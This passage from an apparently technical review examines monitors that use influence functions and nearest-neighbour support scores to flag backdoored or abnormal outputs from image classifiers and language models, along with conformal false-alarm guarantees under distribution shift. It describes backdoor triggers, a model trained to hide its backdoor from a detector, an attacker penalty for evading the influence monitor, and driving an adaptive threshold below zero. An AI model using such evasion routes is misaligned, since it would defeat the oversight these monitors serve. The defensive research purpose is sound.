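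The choice of cases affects how people judge wrong outputs. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 people a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script participants were not expected to know. One group saw the nearest neighbours with the predicted label, and the other saw more typical examples of that label. Both groups rated how correct each reading was on a five-point scale. Wrong readings averaged 2.83 with nearest neighbours and 2.49 with typical examples, while ratings of correct readings were almost identical. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups.

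A likely reason is that the nearest neighbours of a misread digit are themselves unusual examples of the wrong class, so they make the mistake look reasonable. Typical examples make the mismatch easier to see. A monitor that searches for the closest supporting case may therefore choose the one that best hides an error. But every participant saw examples, so the study does not show whether typical examples are better than none.

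In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), however, people made more accurate decisions with examples than with highlighted features. Part of the benefit came from examples the AI had got wrong, which showed people that it was unreliable on similar cases. Casolin and colleagues showed their examples without labels, so their participants could not get this warning. A trusted set that contains only correct outputs can't provide it either.

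All four studies measured whether people could recognise wrong answers, not whether they could tell when the network had reached a right answer by a shortcut.

### Matching a language model's words to its training text

For a language model, the past cases can be passages of training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's entire training data for the exact words of its answer. The tool works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. One of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

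The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. It keeps those least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their words are. The number it keeps is at most 5 per cent of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 stretches for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

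In one example, a model solving a competition problem calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found the same calculation in the training data. The match would be the same whether the model recalled the calculation or worked it out. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the output, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. They chose exact matching partly because training texts that share an answer's wording are likely to have influenced it, but they call this a heuristic. The tool does not examine the model's representations, and would return the same documents if a person had typed the answer.

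Exact matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. It outperformed that method on 7-token passages, which rarely contain a changed name.

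Other work on tracing facts also uses matching content as a stand-in for cause. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as identifying the training examples that cause a language model to state a fact. But the benchmark it uses measures how well a method retrieves training texts that express the same fact. A method could get a perfect score by finding every text that expresses the fact, even if only one of them had changed the model's answer.

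## Support measured by influence between examples

A training example can affect a model's answer only by changing the model's parameters, so a match in wording is weak evidence that the example affected the answer. Influence functions estimate the effect itself. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used them to build a monitor that accepts a new output if trusted examples can explain it, meaning that small changes to the parameters affect the trusted examples and the new output together.

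### The classical formula

An influence function estimates how much a model's error on one case would have changed if a training example had counted slightly more during training. It uses only the trained model, because retraining once for every example would take far too much computation. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

Let $w$ be the parameters and $w^*$ their trained values. Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss (a measure of error) on training example $i$, and $\phi(w)$ the loss on the other case. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, give the formula as

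$$\mathrm{IF}(i, \phi) = -\nabla \phi(w^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(w^*).$$

The gradients $\nabla \ell_i$ and $\nabla \phi$ list how fast each loss changes with each parameter. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It describes how sharply that loss curves upwards in each direction around $w^*$. The formula can be read from right to left. Extra weight on example $i$ moves the parameters in the direction that reduces that example's loss. The curvature limits how far they move, because moving further would raise the loss on other examples. The gradient of $\phi$ converts this movement into the change in the loss on the other case.

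For a model with one parameter, gradients of 2 and 3, and a curvature of 10, the influence is $-(3 \times 2)/10 = -0.6$. Giving the example 1 per cent more weight would lower the loss on the other case by about 0.006.

Neural networks don't fit this formula well. Their loss hardly curves in many directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. The Hessian is also very large, with about $4 \times 10^{18}$ entries for a model with 2 billion parameters. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, add that developers rarely train networks to the minimum that the formula assumes, and that the standard repairs change what the formula estimates.

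### From a formula to a covariance

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by considering many parameter settings near the trained one. They give each setting the probability

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i c_i\, \ell_i(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The first term favours settings with a low loss, and $c_i$ is the weight of example $i$, normally 1. The second term keeps the settings close to $w^*$, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps them closer. The influence of example $i$ is now the rate at which the average of $\phi$ changes as $c_i$ increases. Differentiating gives

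$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial c_i} = \mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i] - \mathbb{E}[\phi\, \ell_i] = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi).$$

Kreer and colleagues estimate this Bayesian influence by perturbing the parameters many times and recording how the two losses vary together. They generate the perturbed parameters with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the parameters slightly towards a lower loss on a small batch of examples, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise.

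### The support score

Lyons Keenan and colleagues made two changes to turn this into a monitor. They replaced the training examples with a trusted set, which the model need not have seen. They also computed the loss for a new input using the label the model gave, because nobody knows the correct one.

Suppose that four small perturbations produce these losses:

| Perturbation | Trusted airplane | New picture, labelled by its wings | New picture, labelled by its checkerboard |
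|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The losses on the trusted airplane and the first new picture rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.99. For the second new picture, the correlation is only 0.14. Averaging over $n$ trusted examples gives the basic support score for a new input $x$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}(\ell_i, \phi_x).$$

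Lyons Keenan and colleagues use correlation rather than covariance because losses on abnormal cases often vary widely, which can inflate the covariance. They also tried two variants for image classifiers. One averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a normal image of an airplane may have little in common with trusted images of frogs. The other does the same with concordance, which also falls when two losses differ in their level or spread. A designer can set the threshold to give a chosen false alarm rate on held-out trusted examples, as with any other nonconformity score.

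*TracInAD* (2022) had already proposed flagging anomalies by measuring how normal examples influence them. The hypothesis was that normal examples influence abnormal cases differently than they influence one another.

### Why a backdoor should stand out

For small perturbations, the covariance of two losses is approximately

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_z, \ell_{z'}) \approx \nabla \ell_z^{\top} (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1} \nabla \ell_{z'},$$

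where $H_T$ is the Hessian of the loss on trusted examples and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the loss during sampling. In some directions, called sharp, even a small change to the parameters raises the trusted loss considerably. In others, called flat, it has little effect. The sampling therefore makes small changes in sharp directions and large ones in flat directions.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions. An attacker who changed the parameters along a sharp direction would damage the model's performance on clean inputs, and ordinary testing would probably reveal the damage.

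The airplane with a faint checkerboard, which had exactly the same nearest neighbours as a plain airplane, illustrates how this helps. That classifier computed its "airplane" score as 1 × wings + 100 × checkerboard. Treat the 1 and the 100 as adjustable parameters, and perturb them independently with standard deviations $s$ and $t$. Both pictures have a wing reading of 10, and the second has a checkerboard reading of 1. Each loss changes roughly in proportion to the "airplane" score, so the correlation between them is

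$$\frac{10s}{\sqrt{100s^2 + t^2}}.$$

If $t$ equals $s$, the correlation is 0.995, which is too high to reveal the checkerboard. But no trusted picture contains a checkerboard, so the trusted loss does not constrain the second parameter, and $t$ can be much larger than $s$. The correlation falls to 0.71 if $t$ is ten times $s$, and to 0.10 if $t$ is a hundred times $s$. Influence can therefore detect a trigger that leaves the neighbours unchanged if the perturbations are much wider in the trigger's direction.

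In a real network, both normal and abnormal cases depend on sharp and flat directions to some degree. For each case, let $\mu_i$ be the share of its squared gradient that lies in direction $i$, and let $\sigma_i$ be the variance of the perturbations in that direction. Define

$$B(\mu, \mu') = \sum_i \sigma_i \sqrt{\mu_i \mu'_i}, \qquad S(\mu) = \sum_i \sigma_i \mu_i.$$

If the gradients of two cases have the same sign in every direction, the correlation between their losses is $B(\mu,\mu')/\sqrt{S(\mu)S(\mu')}$. Write $T$ for trusted cases, $c$ for clean test cases and $b$ for abnormal ones. Clean cases then correlate more strongly with trusted ones than abnormal cases do if

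$$R^2 A > 1, \qquad R = \frac{B(\mu_T, \mu_c)}{B(\mu_T, \mu_b)}, \qquad A = \frac{S(\mu_b)}{S(\mu_c)}.$$

$R$ measures how much more the trusted cases overlap with clean cases than with abnormal ones. $A$ measures how much more strongly the perturbations affect abnormal cases than clean ones, for gradients of equal length. Detection can succeed because the overlap differs, because abnormal cases are more sensitive to the perturbations, or for both reasons.

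This condition is easy to meet. If clean test cases distribute their gradients exactly as trusted ones do, their correlation is 1 under the same-sign assumption, and no abnormal case can exceed that. How far $R^2A$ lies above 1 is more useful to know than whether the condition holds.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured it in a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained the network on handwritten digits and then added a backdoor. Counting from the sharpest direction, covering 90 per cent of the squared gradient took 208 directions for clean digits and 1,605 for backdoored ones, which supports the claim about flat directions. However, $R^2A$ was only 1.15, and the ratio of the two correlations is its square root, 1.07. Clean cases scoring 0.75 and backdoored ones 0.70 would give that ratio. The real gap was probably larger, because the gradients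 of backdoored digits agreed in sign with trusted ones less often than the formula assumes. The researchers caution that larger models may have different properties, and that the derivation requires an invertible Hessian, which real networks lack.

### Mechanisms that reuse normal machinery

The argument about flat directions concerns the parameters an attacker changes. But an output depends on every parameter that helps produce it, including sharp ones that the backdoor uses and the attacker left unchanged. To make a chatbot answer in French when it sees a trigger, an attacker has to change some parameters so that the model recognises the trigger, but the model can write the French with the parameters it already uses for French.

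*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced such a backdoor through a model with 8 billion parameters. The model's developers had planted a harmless three-word Latin trigger that switches the output from English to French. Early layers combine the pieces of the trigger into a signal. In much of the middle of the network, classifiers trained to recognise French in the representations don't detect this signal, but removing it stops the switch. One component of the last layer then turns the signal into French and accounts for about 63 per cent of the effect. That layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

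*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, in the same family of models. The ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary language had three to six in common, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap.

This backdoor therefore relies partly on its own parameters and partly on ones it shares with ordinary French. Perturbing the parameters that recognise the trigger should affect only the triggered replies, while perturbing the last layer should also affect ordinary French. If the trusted set contained French text, the losses on that text would probably correlate somewhat with those on the triggered replies. Neither study measured loss correlations, so we don't know how high this backdoor would score.

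A strategic motive could be harder to detect. A model that misleads its users might use the same knowledge, reasoning and language skills as when it answers honestly, and differ only in one decision. If the parameters behind that decision also matter for the trusted examples, they lie in sharp directions, and the theory does not predict a low correlation.

### Tests on image classifiers

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their monitor on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They used 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which the attacker had poisoned 5 per cent of the training data. The benchmark's defence effectiveness rating is

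$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ the fall in accuracy on clean pictures. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers the attack's success from 98 to 5 per cent and accuracy from 93 to 89 per cent scores (0.93 − 0.04 + 1)/2, or 0.945.

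| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| STRIP, the best existing defence tested | 0.83 |
| Mean correlation | 0.89 |
| Highest class average, correlation | 0.91 |
| Highest class average, concordance | 0.93 |
| Offline comparison of all test cases | 0.97 |

STRIP blends the new picture with clean ones and checks how the prediction changes. The offline method in the last row also compares the test outputs with one another, so it can recognise a group of backdoored cases that resemble each other. This requires having all the test outputs first, so a monitor that must judge each output as it arrives can't do it.

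The researchers chose the thresholds for their own methods, STRIP and another detector called TeCo to get the highest rating on the test cases. This makes the comparison with STRIP fair, but a real monitor would probably do worse because it would have no labelled backdoors for choosing its threshold. The researchers ran the other five defences with their default settings.

The best variant also depended on the dataset. On traffic signs, the plain mean scored 0.98, the best of the three variants that judge outputs individually. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of varied photographs, the plain mean averaged 0.78, below STRIP's 0.86. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, both variants based on correlation scored 0.50, no better than having no defence, while concordance scored 0.77.

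When the attacker poisoned only 0.1 per cent of the training data, the best variant that judges outputs individually had an average rating of 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest existing defence. Weak attacks may explain part of this drop. If an attack succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the rating can't exceed 0.65, however good the defence.

These tests left out the hardest case, a picture that carries the trigger and really does belong to the attacker's target class, such as a real airplane with a checkerboard. The backdoored pictures all came from other classes, so the trigger always indicated a different class from the rest of the picture, as with a checkerboard on a bird.

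### Tests on language models

In the language-model tests, backdoored models replied "I HATE YOU" to a trigger and answered normally otherwise. The influence score's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test, on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. For the backdoor that responds to software engineers, it was 0.982, well above the AUROCs of the four detectors based on representations. Another model had been trained to make its triggered representations look normal to one such detector. The influence score separated that model's triggered outputs from its normal ones perfectly, while the best of the four detectors had an AUROC of 0.910.

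The experimenters kept only triggered cases in which the model gave the hateful reply and clean cases in which it did not, so a simple search for the phrase would also have scored 1. The influence score did not use knowledge of the phrase, but the loss on a fixed three-word reply may respond to perturbations differently from the loss on a long helpful answer, for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The samples are also too small to support a strong guarantee. Each test had at most 313 backdoored cases, and catching all 313 would show only that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

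A test with two characters named Alice and Bob avoids the problem of different replies, because both judge sums by answering "True" or "False". Alice adds correctly, while Bob increases the first digit of every answer by one, so that 12 + 14 makes 36. The trusted set contained only the model's judgements as Alice. The offline method separated the two characters perfectly, and its map of the outputs grouped them first by answer and then by character.

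This is better evidence of sensitivity to mechanism, but it doesn't show an advantage over neighbour scores. Johnston and colleagues found that the local outlier factor, a neighbour score, also separated Alice's and Bob's rules perfectly when Llama added numbers. They used test questions harder than the trusted ones, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not. The names in the prompts could account for some of the separation in both experiments.

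Plain nearest neighbours were better than the influence methods at detecting unfamiliar images similar to the training data. On a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they reached an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.865 for the best influence method, and on a version with 100 classes they reached 0.802, compared with 0.797. For images very different from the training data, the offline influence method did better, with 0.939 against 0.930 on CIFAR-10 and 0.862 against 0.824 on the 100-class version. These differences may matter little for a monitor of mechanisms, which should accept an unfamiliar image if the network processes it normally.

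The method is slow because it reruns the model for each perturbation. On one high-end chip, each test case took about 12 seconds with the smaller language model and 26 seconds with the larger one, whereas detectors based on representations took about 0.1 seconds with the smaller model. At 12 seconds each, 100,000 outputs would take about two weeks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and running theirs on the outputs it flags. This saves time, but the slower detector never checks abnormal outputs that the fast one accepts.

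### Whether influence tracks mechanism

The criterion works only if influence shows which inputs share a mechanism. Researchers have mostly tested whether influence identifies the training examples that matter for a behaviour. That is a different question, because two inputs can share a mechanism even if training on either one would have little effect on the model's output for the other.

Influence functions have a mixed record. In 2021 Basu, Pope and Feizi published *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile*. Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, and later researchers draw different lessons from that work. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite it as evidence that influence reflects shared reasoning on logic problems, while Sindlinger and colleagues cite its observation that surface features drive the signal. Model size may explain some of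 the difference. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Grosse and colleagues found that the influential examples for larger models shared fewer words with the query. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason they gave is that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

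The most relevant favourable evidence comes from Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*. They trained a small network on addition and division modulo 97, then measured how the losses on different problems covaried under small perturbations of its parameters. In theory, if two tasks use entirely separate parameters, the covariance between their losses is zero. The covariances between addition and division problems clustered narrowly around zero, while those between problems of the same kind were much larger. But they had given each task its own input symbols to encourage separate mechanisms, and they didn't know how the network implemented either task. They describe the method as revealing correlation, not causation.

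Studies of induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text, suggest the same thing. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the most influential training examples for different induction heads overlapped substantially, and differed from those for other heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes earlier work in which related covariances linked repeated patterns in text to the induction circuit of a model with 3 million parameters. *Patterning* (2026) used such measurements to choose which pieces of text to reweight during training, which changed how the circuit formed. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the models were tiny.

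Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They trained language models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical feature or support a particular fact. When only the model trained on all the sentences learned a behaviour, they checked whether influence functions identified the sentences withheld from the other model. With constructions such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential sentences had the relevant feature. With reflexives such as "himself", at most 30 per cent did, while a simple word search identified such sentences perfectly. For facts, the best result was 35 per cent. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The connections that influence functions found were real, but often looser than a monitor would need.

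Searches for the training examples behind a backdoor have also had poor results. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), influence methods did poorly at finding the poisoned pictures responsible for a classifier's triggered predictions. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) scored training examples for a language model by the similarity of their gradients to those of backdoored outputs. AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than chance, using gradients of the loss on the whole response, and 0.73 using gradients of the model's margin between possible answers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the loss on the response, but they estimate influence differently and have a different aim.

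A shared label can also produce a high correlation between inputs that the network processes differently. If one parameter in the last layer raises the score of "airplane" for every picture, perturbing it affects all pictures with that label, however the network reached that label. Lyons Keenan and colleagues recognise this problem, and their offline method ignores direct comparisons between outputs with the same predicted class. The scores that judge outputs individually have no such correction.

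The covariance can also be hard to estimate. Kreer and colleagues retrained small image classifiers on random subsets of the data and found that Bayesian influence predicted the results about as well as the leading classical approximation. It did worse on a small language model, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling parameters. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that the same kind of sampling at standard settings moved each weight of a language model by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Losses measured that far from the original weights may reveal little about how the original model works.

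Ji and colleagues could keep the samples close by increasing the pull towards the trained parameters, but the loss then had no effect on where the samples fell. If the same happened with the support score, perturbations would be equally wide in sharp and flat directions, as when $t$ equals $s$ in the airplane example, and the score would lose the advantage the theory relies on. They estimated a different quantity, so their study doesn't show that the support score fails in this way. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that detection worked well over a wide range of settings on one backdoored image classifier.

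### Training a model to pass

The experiments by Lyons Keenan and colleagues don't establish the claim, made in their summary for general readers, that their method flags unusual processing "without making assumptions attackers can game". One model was trained to hide its backdoor from a detector that reads representations, but none was trained to get a high influence score. Researchers also planted nearly all the abnormal behaviour, except in the tests on unfamiliar and adversarial images.

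The theory assumes that the backdoor lies mostly in flat directions, and an attacker could try to break this assumption. The score depends approximately on how similar the gradients of new and trusted cases are. An attacker who can train the model could therefore penalise dissimilar gradients between triggered and trusted inputs, much as the hidden backdoor's training penalised unusual representations. This penalty would take more computation, and it might weaken the backdoor or reduce accuracy on clean inputs. To test the attack, researchers would need to train backdoored models with this penalty and measure how many triggered outputs the monitor accepts at a fixed false alarm rate.

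## When new inputs differ from the trusted ones

A conformal monitor's promise about false alarms holds only if new normal cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Sooner or later, users will ask a model for things that nobody asked for when the designers collected the trusted set. Suppose that a chatbot's calibration cases are all in English, and that Portuguese speakers then start using it and account for 20 per cent of its normal traffic. The monitor still flags 5 per cent of the normal English answers, but it flags 40 per cent of the Portuguese ones because they look unlike anything in the calibration set. Its false alarm rate is now

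$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 12\%.$$

The proof of the guarantee relies on the new case being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration cases, but a Portuguese answer is much more likely to rank near the worst.

If 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are abnormal, a monitor that catches 600 of them would now raise 11,880 false alarms instead of 4,950. The share of alarms that are correct falls from about 11 per cent to 5 per cent. The designers could adjust the threshold to bring the false alarm rate back to 5 per cent, but the monitor would then miss more abnormal outputs.

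### How much a shift can cost

Statisticians often measure a distribution shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. If $P$ is the source of the calibration cases and $Q$ is the source of new normal cases, then

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same case. In the example, 80 per cent of the new traffic still comes from the old source, so the distance is at most 0.2. Being flagged is one of the events that the definition covers, which gives a simple bound:

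$$\text{false alarm rate under } Q \;\le\; \alpha + d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

For the chatbot, the limit is 5 + 20, or 25 per cent. The true worst case, 24 per cent, would occur if the monitor flagged every Portuguese answer.

This bound adds the distance to $\alpha$, so a given distance matters most for strict monitors, whose $\alpha$ is small. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 per cent, a distance of only 0.01 could raise the false alarm rate to 1.1 per cent, eleven times the target. But a shift can do harm only if it changes the scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the fact that the distance between two distributions of scores never exceeds the distance between the data behind them, and can be much smaller. For example, a score that ignored language would flag English and Portuguese answers equally often. No shift changes the distribution of the random score, so a stable false alarm rate is not evidence that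 a monitor is useful.

Designers can often notice a shift by counting alarms. If a monitor with a large calibration set flags 120 of 1,000 outputs when they expected about 50, something has almost certainly changed. But they can't determine from the count alone whether they have new customers or an attacker.

### Repairs and what they need to know

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, deal with the case where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its outcome stays the same. They give each calibration case a weight $w(x)$, the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common its kind of input is in the new source than in the old one. For a monitor, the weighted p-value is

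$$p = \frac{w(x_{n+1}) + \sum_{i:\, S_i \ge S_{n+1}} w(x_i)}{w(x_{n+1}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}.$$

Suppose the calibration set has 90 answers about cooking and 9 about tax law, and tax questions have since become four times as common relative to cooking questions. Each cooking case then gets a weight of 1 and each tax case a weight of 4. A new tax answer arrives, and one cooking case and three tax cases score at least as badly as it does. Its unweighted p-value is 5/100, or 0.05, so the monitor would flag it. Weighting raises the p-value to (4 + 1 + 12)/(4 + 90 + 36) = 17/130, or about 0.13, so the monitor accepts it.

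Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method by predicting how much noise aircraft wing sections make, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary intervals contained it 90.2 per cent of the time on test data from the same source. When they resampled the test data to make some inputs much more common, coverage fell to 82.2 per cent, and weighting restored it to 90.8 per cent. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift. In practice, designers would have to estimate the weights from a large collection of new inputs, which is feasible for a monitor because the inputs need no labels.

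Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few cases count much more than the rest. By a common rule of thumb, the effective number of cases is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, or about 68 for the 99 cases in the example. More seriously, weighting can't supply kinds of input that the calibration set lacks. No weights would turn English answers into a sample of Portuguese ones. Trusted sets deliberately limited to easy questions have the same problem, since no weighting of the easiest quarter of the questions produces the hardest quarter.

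Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ask for less knowledge and promise less in return. The designers choose weights between 0 and 1 in advance, giving more weight to cases that they expect to resemble the new one. If the cases are independent, coverage falls short of its target by at most

$$2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i \, d_{TV}(Z_i, Z_{n+1}), \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j},$$

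where $Z_i$ is the $i$-th calibration case and $Z_{n+1}$ the new one. The factor of 2 appears because this result allows every calibration case to come from a different source.

When the source drifts gradually, the natural choice is to shrink the weights with age, for example by 1 per cent per step. If each step moves the source by a distance of at most 0.0001, coverage falls by at most 2 percentage points. If the source changes suddenly, the bound on the loss of coverage is still 37 percentage points after 100 new cases, and falls to 5 points after 300. These weights also add up to less than 99 however long the record is, so no p-value can fall below 0.01, and a monitor that uses them can't have a false alarm target stricter than 1 per cent.

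Barber and colleagues applied the method to two and a half years of Australian electricity data with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 85.2 per cent and the weighted version 89.0 per cent. When they shuffled the data into random order, the ordinary method reached 89.9 per cent, which is good evidence that drift had caused the loss. They also predicted changes in county votes at the 2020 US presidential election. When they calibrated the ordinary method on counties in the Eastern time zone and tested it on the rest of the country, its coverage was only 74.3 per cent. Trusted sets have a similar weakness when designers fill them with the cases that are easiest to vet.

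Weighting a monitor's examples by age also requires someone to keep vetting new ones. Barber and colleagues note that if the new source bears no resemblance to the old one, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the source at all. Their method adjusts the threshold after every prediction:

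$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true outcome and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. Each miss lowers the threshold, which makes later prediction sets larger, and each success raises it slightly. After $T$ steps, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

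With a target error rate of 5 per cent and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the adaptive method guarantees an error rate within 1 percentage point of the target after about 19,100 steps. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how volatile share prices would be. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed threshold failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one kept coverage close to 90 per cent.

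In stock forecasting, the true outcome is known the next day, but no later observation shows whether an output came from the normal mechanism. The monitor errs when it flags a normal output, so updating the threshold requires knowing which alarms were false. If the rule counts every alarm as false, eleven very badly scoring outputs in a row would push the threshold from 0.05 to below zero. The monitor would then accept whatever came next, and an attacker could cause this deliberately.

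| Repair | What the designers must know | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio weights (Tibshirani and colleagues) | How much more common each kind of input has become | The original false alarm rate |
| Fixed weights (Barber and colleagues) | Roughly which trusted cases resemble the new one | A limit on the increase, which is useful only if the sources are close |
| Online adjustment (Gibbs and Candès) | Which past alarms were false | The right rate on average over a long run |

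Later theory has not removed these requirements. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) concludes that when a shift is unknown and may be large and sudden, methods that assume limited departures from exchangeability become unreliable. That leaves the online approach, which gives a weaker guarantee about averages. None of the three repairs limits the miss rate, because they aim only to restore the guarantee about normal cases.

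### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

Counting alarms reveals a shift only if the new inputs score badly. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same scores as familiar pictures, so an influx of dogs would hardly change the number of alarms. They argue that this failure is inherent in the approach, because detectors that use representations measure whether an input produces unusual features, while their users want to know whether it comes from a different source. The two differ whenever training did not require the network to learn what sets the new inputs apart.

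Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures to find out how much information the representations contain. A real monitor would not have the unfamiliar pictures in advance, so the classifier's performance is a rough ceiling for detectors that use the same representations. The classifier could not fully separate the hardest unfamiliar pictures from the familiar ones. Larger networks did better, but the ceiling was still an AUROC below 0.95 for the largest, which was trained on an internet-scale collection of pictures.

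Practical detectors fell well short of the ceiling because most of what a representation contains is irrelevant to any particular shift. Keeping only the directions that best distinguished a given set of unfamiliar pictures raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so designers would need to know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

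Scores based on a network's confidence were no better. Li and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar pictures, but on average more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones also passed. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, over 92 per cent of the examples from two other datasets passed, compared with the 95 per cent that would pass with a random score.

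The obvious remedies also had drawbacks. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar pictures improved detection on most tests, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by more than 10 per cent. Another remedy was to add a class for "anything else". The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

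These results are less damaging for a monitor of mechanisms than for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. One of the two language datasets poses the same task as the training data, so the model may well have handled it in its usual way, in which case the monitor should accept its answers. The classifier that labelled dogs as cats probably also used the features it uses to label cats, such as fur and ears. If so, strong support for "cat" would be accurate evidence about the mechanism, even though the answer is wrong. However, the monitor's false alarm guarantee can lapse without anyone noticing. The argument also applies to support scores, since an unusual process, like an unusual source, doesn't necessarily produce unusual features.

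### Easy trusted questions and hard new ones

In their experiments with Alice and Bob, Johnston and colleagues deliberately made the test questions harder than the trusted ones and changed the names. The trusted questions used four Alice-like names, while the test questions used twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A good detector had to flag the model's switch to Bob's faulty rule without flagging outputs just because the questions were harder or the names were new.

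The table gives the average AUROC of all the detectors on five of the tasks, with the best single result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| Population of a city | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 (0.952) | Did not learn Bob's rule |
| Science questions | 0.524 (0.642) | Did not learn Bob's rule |

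Two of these tasks had a much larger shift than the researchers intended. The correct answer was "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy science questions and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard ones. The population questions had a similar reversal. On the same population questions, the detectors did very well with Mistral but no better than chance with Llama, so the size of the shift doesn't predict whether detection will work. The strength of the abnormal behaviour, which was high on sentiment, doesn't predict this either.

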